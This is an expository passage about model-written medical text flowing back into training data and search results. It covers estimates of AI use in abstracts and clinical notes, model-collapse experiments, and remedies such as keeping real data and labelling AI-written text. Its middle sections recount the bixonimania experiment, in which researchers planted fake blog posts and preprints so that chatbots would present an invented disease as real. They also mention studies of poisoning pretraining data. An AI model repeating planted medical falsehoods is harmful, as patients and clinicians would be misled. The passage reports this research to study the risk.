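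If 10 percent of abstracts would normally contain at least one of these words and 25 percent now do, authors probably used a model on at least 15 percent of all abstracts. The true share should be higher, since a model can also write an abstract without any of these words. Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024, and on about 40 percent in some groups of papers. Use has probably grown since then, but it is harder to measure this way once authors learn to delete the telltale words.

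The estimate includes every abstract that a model changed noticeably, even if it only improved the English. A cardiologist in Seoul who uses ChatGPT this way is still reporting her own results. A later model that trains on her abstract learns about real patients through another model's prose, which may reduce the variety of the language but doesn't add a false medical claim.

A model that writes a text without such a source can do more damage. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health topics. Of their 176 citations, 35 were to publications that did not exist, and 64 of the other 141 contained bibliographic errors. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may do better, but a paper published with such citations remains in the literature.

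Surveys show that many researchers use language models, but not how much text the models write. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that nearly 70 percent of mental health scientists in one study used ChatGPT for research tasks, including coding and administration as well as writing.

The most quoted figure for websites covers articles on all subjects, not just health. In 2025 the marketing company Graphite ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector and estimated that models were writing about half of new articles by late 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and health pages may differ from the rest of the web. Hospital pages on asthma probably have a human author or editor more often than pages that sell supplements.

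Figures for health records also mostly measure adoption. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, cite data showing that 31.5 percent of US hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7 percent planned to adopt it soon. These figures don't give a share of text, and neither does the 30 percent of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey who write notes or instructions with AI. For that, one would need

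share of text written by models = (share of clinicians who use them) × (share of their notes drafted this way) × (share of each draft that survives editing)

If 30 percent of clinicians used a model for half their notes and kept 80 percent of each draft, and everyone wrote about the same amount, models would have written 12 percent of the text. The figures of half and 80 percent are guesses. A hospital could calculate them from its software logs if the software stores both the draft and the signed note.

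Copying makes the share harder to estimate. In 2022 Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues found that about half of the text in the records of one US health system duplicated earlier text about the same patient, so records were repetitive well before language models arrived. If a doctor fails to correct a drafted sentence in March, it may reappear in notes from June and September, and each copy makes it look better established.

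AI-written notes also differ from AI-written articles in their source. An AI scribe works from what the patient and doctor said, so although it can make mistakes, much of the information in the note is new and comes from a person. A chatbot asked for a general article about the patient's illness mostly rearranges what it has already learned.

### From the page into the training data

Web pages have the shortest route into training. Developers start with large collections of automatically gathered pages, extract the text, and filter it with other programs. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the quality filters usually rely on indirect signs, such as whether a page resembles Wikipedia or seems educational. A model-written article on low blood sodium is likely to pass even if the treatment it recommends is wrong, because it is orderly and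 grammatical.

Medical papers that are free to read online can take the same route, and so can preprints, which authors post before peer review. Peer review and retraction provide some protection that ordinary web pages lack, but retracting a paper doesn't remove it from a collection that a developer has already downloaded.

Some developers also add model-written text to the training data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests ways of having a model rewrite web pages, for example as tutorials, and one of its set-ups produced more than 10 million documents. The third premise is clearly true in this sense, but such text is a poor example of the loop that Choudhury and Chaudhry fear, because the developers know where it came from and can measure whether it helps. The harder case is text with no record of whether a person or a model wrote it.

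Web crawlers can't reach most health records because they are private, so developers need access through a hospital or a software supplier. In 2022, researchers at the University of Florida and the chip maker Nvidia reported training a medical language model, GatorTron, on more than 82 billion words of clinical notes with identifying details removed. GatorTron is evidence that developers train on health records, but not that they have trained on records full of AI-written text, because the notes were written before ChatGPT was released.

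He and colleagues describe how a model's mistakes could spread this way. A patient has a small pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung) that is barely visible on the X-ray. AI-assisted reports repeatedly state "no acute findings" and stay in the record. A later model trained on these images and reports learns that such an X-ray is normal. If the doctors who sign the reports also miss the faint sign, nothing in the record contradicts the reports.

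The same paper asserts that AI-generated content is already entering the data used for new medical models. Its experiments don't show how often this happens, because He and colleagues generated the contaminated text themselves from older material, such as notes released for a 2014 research competition. Collections that old contain no LLM output and will remain useful for training, but they don't cover drugs approved since then. Developers who want a current model therefore need newer notes, which are more likely to include AI drafts.

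### Conversations with chatbots

Developers can also train models on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. OpenAI changed its rules on this for some health conversations in November 2026. The change affects people who link medical records or data from services such as Apple Health to ChatGPT, a feature available in the United States.

When OpenAI first launched ChatGPT Health in January, it said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that conversations in this service did not train its foundation models, the general models behind its products. In July, OpenAI repeated the promise for the wider launch, saying it would not train these models on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever training setting the user had chosen.

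OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, keeps only part of that promise. OpenAI still says it doesn't train its foundation models on data that users sync from their accounts. But it may now use conversations that refer to those data, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Seugling, citing Becker's Hospital Review, describes this as a reversal of the July statement. The relevant setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from its business and healthcare workspaces.

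Suppose a patient links her chart to ChatGPT and asks what her last visit note means, and ChatGPT quotes three sentences from the note in its reply. The synced note can't be used to train the foundation models, but the conversation that quotes it may be eligible. If an AI scribe drafted the note, the conversation contains text from two models, and the patient's question may be the only part that a person wrote.

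This makes the loop easier to complete, but some health conversations could already be used for training. Under the July rules, those that didn't use connected data followed the user's ordinary training setting. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so these conversations probably far outnumber the ones that refer to a linked chart.

Training on a conversation also doesn't have to teach a model to imitate its old answers. If a patient writes back that the rash turned out to be shingles, a developer can use the exchange as an example of a mistake to avoid. Web pages seldom include such corrections. But a patient satisfied with a wrong answer won't correct it, and a developer who treats her silence or thumbs-up as approval could reinforce the error. The notice doesn't specify how OpenAI uses the conversations, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

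### An invented disease

A Swedish experiment tested whether false medical text could get from the web into chatbots' answers. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints about it.

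The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", that the methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and that the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024), the second preprint, looks much more ordinary. It describes a randomized trial in which half of 50 participants spent twelve hours a day under blue light for four weeks. But an attentive reader might have noticed that the stated wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red.

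Chatbots repeated the invention within weeks. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, which makes it easy for a model to accept the premise. Others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Scientific American reports that when Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned how long she spent in front of screens.

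A few planted texts were enough to make several widely used chatbots present a nonexistent disease, bixonimania, as real, though the experiment doesn't show how often they did so. A viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but AI Central traced that number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about training than many accounts suggest. Osmanovic Thunström presents it as a demonstration of how text gets from web crawls into models, but Copilot was describing the disease only weeks after the first blog post, and developers usually need months to train and test a model. Copilot searches the web when it answers, so it very probably found the planted pages that way. Answers from 2025 could have come from training or search, and the experiment could not distinguish between them.

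Events in the medical literature resemble the proposed loop more closely. The journal Cureus published a paper that cited one of the fake preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. According to Scientific American, Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. AI Central reports that she suspects the paper's authors relied on AI tools to compile their references. If she is right on both points, a false claim passed through a model into a journal and from there back into models' answers. Her explanation for the citation is plausible, but researchers also cited papers they hadn't read long before chatbots existed.

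The corrections came slowly. Cureus retracted its paper in March 2026, after the journal Nature made inquiries. The second preprint under the fictitious authors' names (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) was online for almost two years before its host server withdrew it on 10 April 2026.

Bixonimania was one invented disease with a few planted sources. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a far larger test by Omar and colleagues, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. They sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models, using material such as real hospital discharge notes and health myths from social media. The models' safeguards could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language. The false claims were in the prompts, so this test didn't examine training either, but it gives a reason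 to doubt that developers could simply use a language model to remove false medical statements from their training data.

### Looking up what another model wrote

Copilot's answers about bixonimania illustrate a loop that needs no training. The loop runs through the search step built into many medical products, which *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) calls retrieval-augmented generation. If a model wrote one of the documents the search finds, that document's errors can appear in the new answer the same day. Somebody may then publish that answer on another page, where a later search can find it.

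This retrieval loop is faster than the training loop and easier to break. Removing a page from the search index stops a model from finding it, and a prominent correction can outrank the original error. Several chatbots began to describe bixonimania correctly after Nature reported on the experiment. But when a model has learned an error in training, the developer has to retrain the model or add a correction afterwards that may not work reliably.

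Search quality matters a great deal here. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a study in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six models with web search about the day's news. The models were generally accurate, and their errors usually came from retrieving unhelpful articles. A medical tool that searches only journals and guidelines has a smaller problem than one that searches the open web, though the Cureus paper shows that the problem also occurs in journals.

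Search software may also favour model-written pages. In 2024 Sunhao Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite human-written documents without changing their meaning, and found that neural search systems tended to rank the rewritten versions higher. Commercial search engines also weigh many other factors, such as a site's reputation. Graphite, which estimated that models write about half of new web articles, found that human-written articles dominated Google's results.

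Citations only partly protect against this loop. They let a doctor check that a source exists and supports the answer. But if the source is an unchecked page written by a model, she may find the same mistake there and take it as confirmation. Two such pages are even more misleading, because she has no reason to suspect they share an origin.

### Warnings that change what happens next

Hospitals also use prediction models, which usually produce a number or an alert instead of text. In 2024, 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic health records, according to figures that He and colleagues cite. These models can distort their own training data even when no one over-trusts them.

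Suppose that patients with a certain pattern of blood results have a 40 percent risk of dying if nobody intervenes, and a model alerts doctors when the risk exceeds 30 percent. Doctors act on 80 percent of the alerts, and treatment halves the risk. The death rate in the new records is then

recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − share of alerts acted on × reduction from treatment)

= 40% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 24%

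If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the model learns that the pattern carries a 24 percent risk. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop. Doctors who depended on them may then treat fewer of these patients, and the death rate rises again.

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with records from about 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems. A single round of retraining reduced the specificity of a model that predicted deaths by 9 to 39 percent, depending on the simulated conditions. Specificity is the share of patients not at risk whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The simulation shows that the mechanism can do substantial damage, but not how often hospitals retrain models in this way.

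Careful checking helps in the self-referential learning loop, because an error that a doctor corrects never reaches the next model. With prediction models, the next model will still learn from misleading records even if every alert is right and every doctor responds well, because the recorded risk falls as the alerts save more lives. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients triggered an alert and what treatment followed, so that the people who retrain the model can estimate what would have happened otherwise. Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would give a better estimate, but few doctors would agree to that if they believed the alerts worked.

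## Does training on model-written medical text make models worse?

Language models get worse when model-written medical text replaces the human-written text they learn from. In the main medical experiment, after four rounds of this, a program that reports on chest X-rays wrote nearly identical, reassuring reports for healthy and sick patients. The damage is much smaller when the human-written text stays in the training data, and models can improve when trained on carefully chosen synthetic data (model-made text or images). Rare findings remain a concern, because a model can stop reporting them while its average score rises.

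Model collapse is researchers' term for the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It corresponds to the fourth premise of the self-referential learning loop. That premise is fairly easy to test because researchers can run several generations of training in weeks.

### How repeated copying loses information

Suppose a simple model learns how blood sodium varies among patients by fitting a bell curve to *n* measurements. It then generates *n* artificial measurements, and the next model fits a new curve to those. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the measurements most probable. Its variance, which describes the width of the curve, is the average squared distance of the measurements from their own mean. Measurements tend to lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average each new curve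 is a little too narrow:

expected variance after *k* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ × original variance

With 100 measurements per round, only 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. About one patient in 740 has a sodium level more than three standard deviations below the average. On the narrower curve, that three-deviation threshold is five standard deviations below the average, so the model would almost never produce a level that low. With 10,000 measurements per round, 100 rounds would remove only 1 percent of the variance.

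Statisticians can correct the estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. Both can be true. For example, if each round multiplied the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average multiplier would be 1, but one round of each would leave only 0.75 of the variance. The variance would therefore shrink in most sequences of models, but grow so large in a few that the average stayed constant.

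Rare findings can disappear more abruptly. If a finding occurs in 1 report in 1,000, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 reports doesn't contain it is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that learns only from the frequencies in that sample gives the finding a probability of zero. It never writes the finding, so later samples can't contain it unless real data reintroduces it.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out what happens over many rounds. If a finding appears λ times in the original data, the probability that it has disappeared by round *k* is about exp(−λ*g*ₖ). Here *g*₁ = 1, and each later value is 1 − exp(−*g*) of the one before. Their formula gives these results:

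| Reports with the finding at the start | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 4 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 69% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 15% | 42% |
| 10 | less than 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

In these simple models, the time it takes to lose a finding is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data. Common findings therefore disappear slowly, and large collections of text protect all but the rarest. Language models can lose variety much faster, partly because of how they generate text.

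### The experiment that made the idea famous

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of its training data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. They identify three sources of error that can build up over generations: the chance effects of sampling, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training procedures.

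They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. They trained it on the articles, had it write a synthetic collection of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. They measured the results by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

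The later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well than the first one and sometimes wrote text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every round of training, performance fell only slightly.

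The loss was also limited when models were trained without any original text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of the study, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. Those models were worse, but they had still learned part of the task.

### Four generations of medical text

In January 2026, He et al. published the most detailed test of this question in medicine. They trained a model on real clinical documents and had it write synthetic ones, then trained the next model only on those. After four such generations, they compared the results with the model trained on real documents. Each generation started from the same general-purpose model, so any decline came from the training text rather than from training one model for longer.

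| Task | Model | Measure | Trained on real text | After four generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing radiology reports | GPT-2 | Different words used | 12,078 | about 200 |
| Writing eye clinic notes | Qwen3-8B | Different words used | 11,195 | 37,456 |
| Describing chest X-rays | R2GenGPT | Share of reports that were unique | 96.2% | 0.9% |

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 216,307 radiology reports. Real reports mention masses, nodules and fractures, but the researchers found none of these in their sample of fourth-generation reports. In instructions for patients leaving hospital, specific advice, such as how to take a medicine or when to return, also fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words.

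The much larger Qwen3-8B failed differently. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but many of the new words were unrelated to eyes, and terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent. A developer who monitored only vocabulary size would have concluded that the model was improving. The extra words also show a limit of the sampling calculation. A pretrained model can still produce words it learned earlier that are missing from its latest training text, but these may not be the words that were lost.

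The third model, R2GenGPT, combines an image-reading program with Meta's Llama 2. Every generation used the same 9,781 real chest X-rays, and only the training reports were synthetic. Despite the real images, by the fourth generation the model wrote almost the same report whatever the X-ray showed. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite serious disease, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent.

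Two physicians also edited discharge summaries for 25 patients until they were acceptable, without knowing which model generation had written each one. They changed 56.8 percent of the text from a model trained on real summaries, 65.4 percent from the next generation, and an average of 87.6 percent from the two after that. Quality clearly declined, but even the first model's drafts needed more than half their text changed. A hospital would be unlikely to buy such a tool, so the test doesn't show how quickly a good product would decline.

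Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models for several rounds on questions about medical research. In one condition, each round used the previous model's answers, while in the other it always used the original human-written ones. With the larger model, the share of diseases and chemicals in its answers that also appeared in the source text fell by 24 percentage points in the first condition and rose by 9 in the second, so repeated training alone can't explain the decline.

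The synthetic condition also made that model's answers longer, from 42 to 60 words on average. This is an unfortunate combination, since people tend to trust longer answers more. But Bhandari and Lingthep matched disease and chemical names by exact wording, so a correct synonym would have counted as unsupported. The fall therefore doesn't measure how many answers were medically wrong.

### Why four rounds were enough

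Suresh and colleagues' formulas predict a slow loss because they assume that each model samples faithfully from what it has learned. Text generators usually don't. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes the probability of each word to

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely words more likely and rare words rarer. For GPT-2's radiology reports, He and colleagues used 0.7. Suppose the model gives "nodule" a probability of 1 percent and "normal" 99 percent at some point in a report. At a temperature of 0.7, it writes "nodule" there only 0.14 percent of the time. If the next model learns this rate exactly and uses the same setting, it writes "nodule" 0.008 percent of the time.

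The researchers also excluded the least likely words at each step, which could remove "nodule" in the first round. These settings are common because they make text more coherent, but they also make it less varied with every generation, no matter how many reports the model writes. The experiment is a reasonable simulation of careless reuse, but it provides little evidence of how fast collapse would happen with other settings.

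### Figures that don't agree

Several results in He and colleagues' paper contradict each other, including some of the most alarming ones. For example, the X-ray model's safety score gives equal weight to detecting serious findings, avoiding invented ones, and producing useful reports. The paper reports a 70 percent fall in this score in one passage, but a figure caption gives a fall from 0.843 to 0.381, which is 55 percent.

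The caption is almost certainly right. By the fourth generation, the model detected 8 percent of serious findings and invented findings in about 20 percent of reports. Those two components alone contribute (0.08 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.29 to the score. A 70 percent fall would have left a score of 0.25, which is impossible even if the reports were completely useless.

The results for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, are harder to reconcile. The abstract lists pneumothorax among the findings that vanish from model-written text. In one part of the results, its detection falls from 82 to 30 percent, but in another it rises from 34.2 to 95.2 percent. The researchers interpret the rise as the model reporting pneumothorax in nearly every case.

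That interpretation is hard to believe, because the fourth-generation model also called 95.2 percent of the X-rays normal and its rate of invented findings hadn't risen. More likely, the reports contained a stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax" and the count missed the "no". The fall to 30 percent is more plausible, since it fits the average of 8 percent across the five serious findings. The paper also gives two figures for the share of X-rays called normal at the start, 60 and 40.1 percent, perhaps because someone swapped the normal and abnormal shares.

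The false reassurance figure is consistent within the paper, but its meaning is unclear. If the model called 95 percent of all X-rays normal, it must have wrongly reassured far more than 40 percent of the patients with serious disease, unless disease was very rare in the sample. The 40.3 percent may therefore be a share of all reports, or count only reports with particular wording. The collapse itself appears in several separate measures, so these problems don't cast doubt on it, but they are a good reason not to quote single percentages as estimates of clinical risk.

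### Adding real reports, more text or a filter

He and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-2, with 5,000 radiology reports per generation in most conditions. They mixed in different shares of real reports, increased the amount of synthetic text, or filtered what went into the mixture. A model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text. After four generations, the results were:

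| Training text in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| All synthetic, 5,000 reports | 211.5 |
| All synthetic, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.19 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

Raising the share of real reports in the training data from zero to 25 percent lowered perplexity far more than further increases did. Going from 25 to 75 percent lowered it by only another two points. The researchers tested nothing between zero and 25 percent, so a smaller share might have prevented most of the damage.

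A model can have low perplexity on real reports and still not write like a radiologist. With 25 percent real reports in its training data, GPT-2 predicted real text fairly well, yet its own output contained only 43 different words. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, not the range of words it generates, which the generation settings narrow further.

The vocabulary counts are also puzzling. The model trained with no real reports used 62 words, while the one trained with 25 percent real reports used only 43. For the model with no real reports, the paper also gives two different ratios, 196 and 140, of perplexity on real text to perplexity on its own output. The researchers may have measured the output in two ways, in which case the two word counts aren't comparable.

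Adding more synthetic text made perplexity worse. This fits the effect of temperature, since the extra reports came from the same narrowed source.

The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports. With 25 percent real text, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 to 93 words but barely changed perplexity. A 93-word vocabulary is still far too small to be useful to a radiologist. The principle is useful, because a developer with room for only some of the real reports should keep those that are hardest to replace with synthetic ones.

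### Does new text replace the old?

The strongest results on model collapse come from experiments in which each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Real collections, such as PubMed, keep their older records when a new model comes out.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to all the earlier data. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, the models' error on test stories rose with each generation. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the original data but not whether human writing has special value.

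They also proved a version of the result for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship. Under replacement, each round adds the same amount of error. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data in round *i*, so its errors change the fit by about 1/*i* and add about 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. These are the errors relative to a model trained on real data alone:

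| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulation (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The medical results are compatible with this. If each generation adds as much text as there was at the start, a quarter of the collection is still original after three generations. With that share of real reports, the model trained by He and colleagues had a perplexity of 8.19 instead of 211.5.

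Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of rare data. They consider a catastrophic rise in average error unlikely because developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better. They expect some rare data to disappear but can't predict how much or how quickly. Two of the researchers also worked on the accumulation study, so the group's judgment isn't independent of it.

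Accumulating data also doesn't guarantee that models avoid collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero. But it also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Old medical records can't cover a disease discovered next year. If AI tools draft most of the early notes about that disease, models will learn about it mainly from synthetic text, no matter how many old notes about other diseases the training data contains.

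### Models that improve on synthetic text

Developers already use synthetic text without ruining their models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta on different mixtures of synthetic and ordinary text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy in predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse than those trained on ordinary pages.

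When a model rephrases a human-written page, it keeps much of the page's information, but when it writes a textbook from a few keywords, the content depends on what it learned in earlier training. For the same reason, AI scribes' notes should make better training material than chatbots' general articles. But Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so they couldn't observe losses that build up over repeated rounds.

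*RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports improvement in medicine, on rare diseases. A model wrote its own practice questions, searched 57 million medical passages and question-answer pairs for each one, and based the answer on what it found. A checking step then rejected questions whose answers contradicted newly retrieved evidence. The system also aimed for questions that the model in training answered correctly about half the time, to keep the training focused on its weaknesses.

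On 2,452 hospital cases of rare disease, the larger model's accuracy rose from 33.4 to 51.6 percent. Real labelled cases alone had raised it to 42.1 percent before the practice questions began. An independent audit judged 84 percent of the accepted questions valid, so the model improved even though some of its questions were faulty.

When the researchers used a fixed set of model-written questions instead, accuracy peaked and then collapsed. The same thing happened when they continued training on the real labelled cases, so repeated training on a fixed set of questions probably caused the collapse, whether or not a model wrote them.

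Synthetic cases can also supply examples of diseases that ordinary records rarely contain. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic cases, which the researchers generated from structured databases of diseases and their symptoms. It performed about as well as one trained only on real case reports. People had compiled those databases, so the synthetic cases conveyed human knowledge, much as rephrased pages do.

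### Losses that an average can hide

In this invented example, a new model is better than its predecessor on common diseases but much worse on rare ones:

| | Share of test cases | Old model's accuracy | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Rare diseases | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Overall | 100% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

A developer who looked only at the overall score would release the new model. A test of 1,000 cases would include just ten rare ones, perhaps each with a different disease. Even a developer who examined those ten separately could mistake the model's worse results for chance.

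Some experiments show this kind of uneven change. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, trained a Llama 3 model on synthetic school mathematics problems. Several of its stronger skills improved, such as solving problems about money, while weaker ones, including algebra, got worse. In the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a program that generated faces from accumulated data kept its average error under much better control than when new data replaced the old. It still varied major features such as gender, but stopped producing some rare ones, such as glasses.

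Both results come from small models outside medicine. But they make it reasonable to worry about rare findings even when data accumulate and benchmark scores rise. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little text online, similarly argues that the danger is that models will become narrow rather than produce gibberish.

The physician Pei Fan Shih calls the medical version interpretative drift. *Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a future model reads a cancer patient's PET/CT scan. The model correctly reports a spot with a high tracer uptake of 12.4, but explains it as normal activity when the cancer is spreading. The number is right and the prose is fluent, so a busy doctor might accept the explanation.

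Such an error would be much harder to notice than the collapse in He and colleagues' experiment, where fewer than 1 percent of the X-ray reports were unique. A radiologist would surely notice that much repetition. In interpretative drift, a model would keep its variety and its accuracy with numbers but lose its judgment about unusual cases. Shih acknowledges that this is speculative and that nobody has observed it at scale.

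Shih also writes that training on synthetic data "inevitably" causes irreversible collapse, but the results on accumulation don't support so strong a claim. The narrower idea is still worth testing. Researchers could give successive generations of a model the same abnormal measurements and count how often each generation labels them harmless.

### Labels on AI-written text

If developers knew which notes a model had written, they could exclude them from training, give them less weight or check them first. In health records, He and colleagues want permanent labels on AI-generated content. Shih proposes labels as part of a "Data Purity Standard", along with protected stores of records that doctors wrote without AI. Such labels record provenance, meaning whether a person, a model or both wrote a text.

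A hospital can label model-written text either by having its record software store each note's origin with the note, or by using a statistical watermark, which slightly changes the model's choice of words so that a program can recognise the text later. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists watermarks among the proposed ways to filter synthetic data out of training sets.

Watermarks work poorly on short text. Suppose the software favours a secret half of the vocabulary, so that 60 percent of the words in a watermarked text come from that half instead of the usual 50. A 1,000-word article would then contain about 600 favoured words instead of the expected 500, give or take 16, which is an unmistakable difference. But the conclusions of radiology reports in He and colleagues' data averaged only 26 words. A conclusion of that length would contain about 16 favoured words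 instead of the expected 13, give or take 2.5, which could easily be chance. A doctor's edits would weaken the signal further.

A stored label is therefore the better choice inside a hospital, where the software already has a record of which notes it drafted. It would also avoid the mistakes of programs that try to detect model-written text. *Position* warns that such programs may delete authentic but unusual language, which in a medical collection could include a doctor's description of an atypical case. But the label has to stay with the text when someone copies a sentence into a later note or transfers the record to another hospital, and Shih expects incompatible record systems to make this difficult and expensive.

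Excluding every labelled note could also distort the data. If 80 percent of a hospital's doctors use an AI scribe, the remaining notes come from the other 20 percent, who may work in different specialties and see different patients. Labels would be more useful if hospitals stored them with both the model's draft and the version the doctor signed. Developers could then see what the doctor changed and train the next model on those corrections.

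Labels are less effective on the open web, where anyone can remove them or use a model that doesn't add them. They are most practical in health records, where developers also have few other ways to tell whether a person or a model wrote the text.

### A minimum share of human-written text

He and colleagues suggest that training data may need to be at least 50 to 75 percent real. Their experiments support keeping real data but don't establish that threshold, because the share needed depended on what they measured. For perplexity, 25 percent real data gave most of the benefit. In a separate test of a chest X-ray generator, the share of images that looked male rose from 53 to 70 percent after four synthetic generations, but including 50 percent real images kept it at 53 percent. Including 25 percent real images did not reduce the distortion in patients' ages, and 75 percent removed only about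 a quarter of it.

A percentage also doesn't guarantee that any particular disease is in the data. If 1,250 of 5,000 training reports are real, a finding that occurs in 1 real report in 1,000 is missing from all of them with a probability of

(1 − 0.001)¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29

With 3,750 real reports, the probability falls to 2 percent. But a developer could do better with a smaller share of real reports by deliberately including 50 that describe the finding. For rare diseases, requiring a minimum number of verified cases would be more sensible than requiring a minimum share of real text.

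Older human-written records may contain few patients from some groups, repeat past prejudices or recommend treatments that doctors have since abandoned. Shih acknowledges these faults and proposes regular audits of the protected stores, which would have to keep growing as medicine changes.

### Does a doctor's signature make text safe to train on?

He and colleagues also want a clinician to vouch for AI-generated documents that patients will read. A careful check would help both the patient and any model later trained on the document. But clinicians often miss errors in model-written advice, and a signature doesn't show how long the doctor spent on the document.

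The physician test doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that human review fails in practice. The two physicians had instructions to correct every summary, and they changed most of the text in the worst ones, so they evidently noticed problems. To test ordinary review, researchers would have to give busy doctors fluent summaries with a few errors and count how many they signed unchanged.

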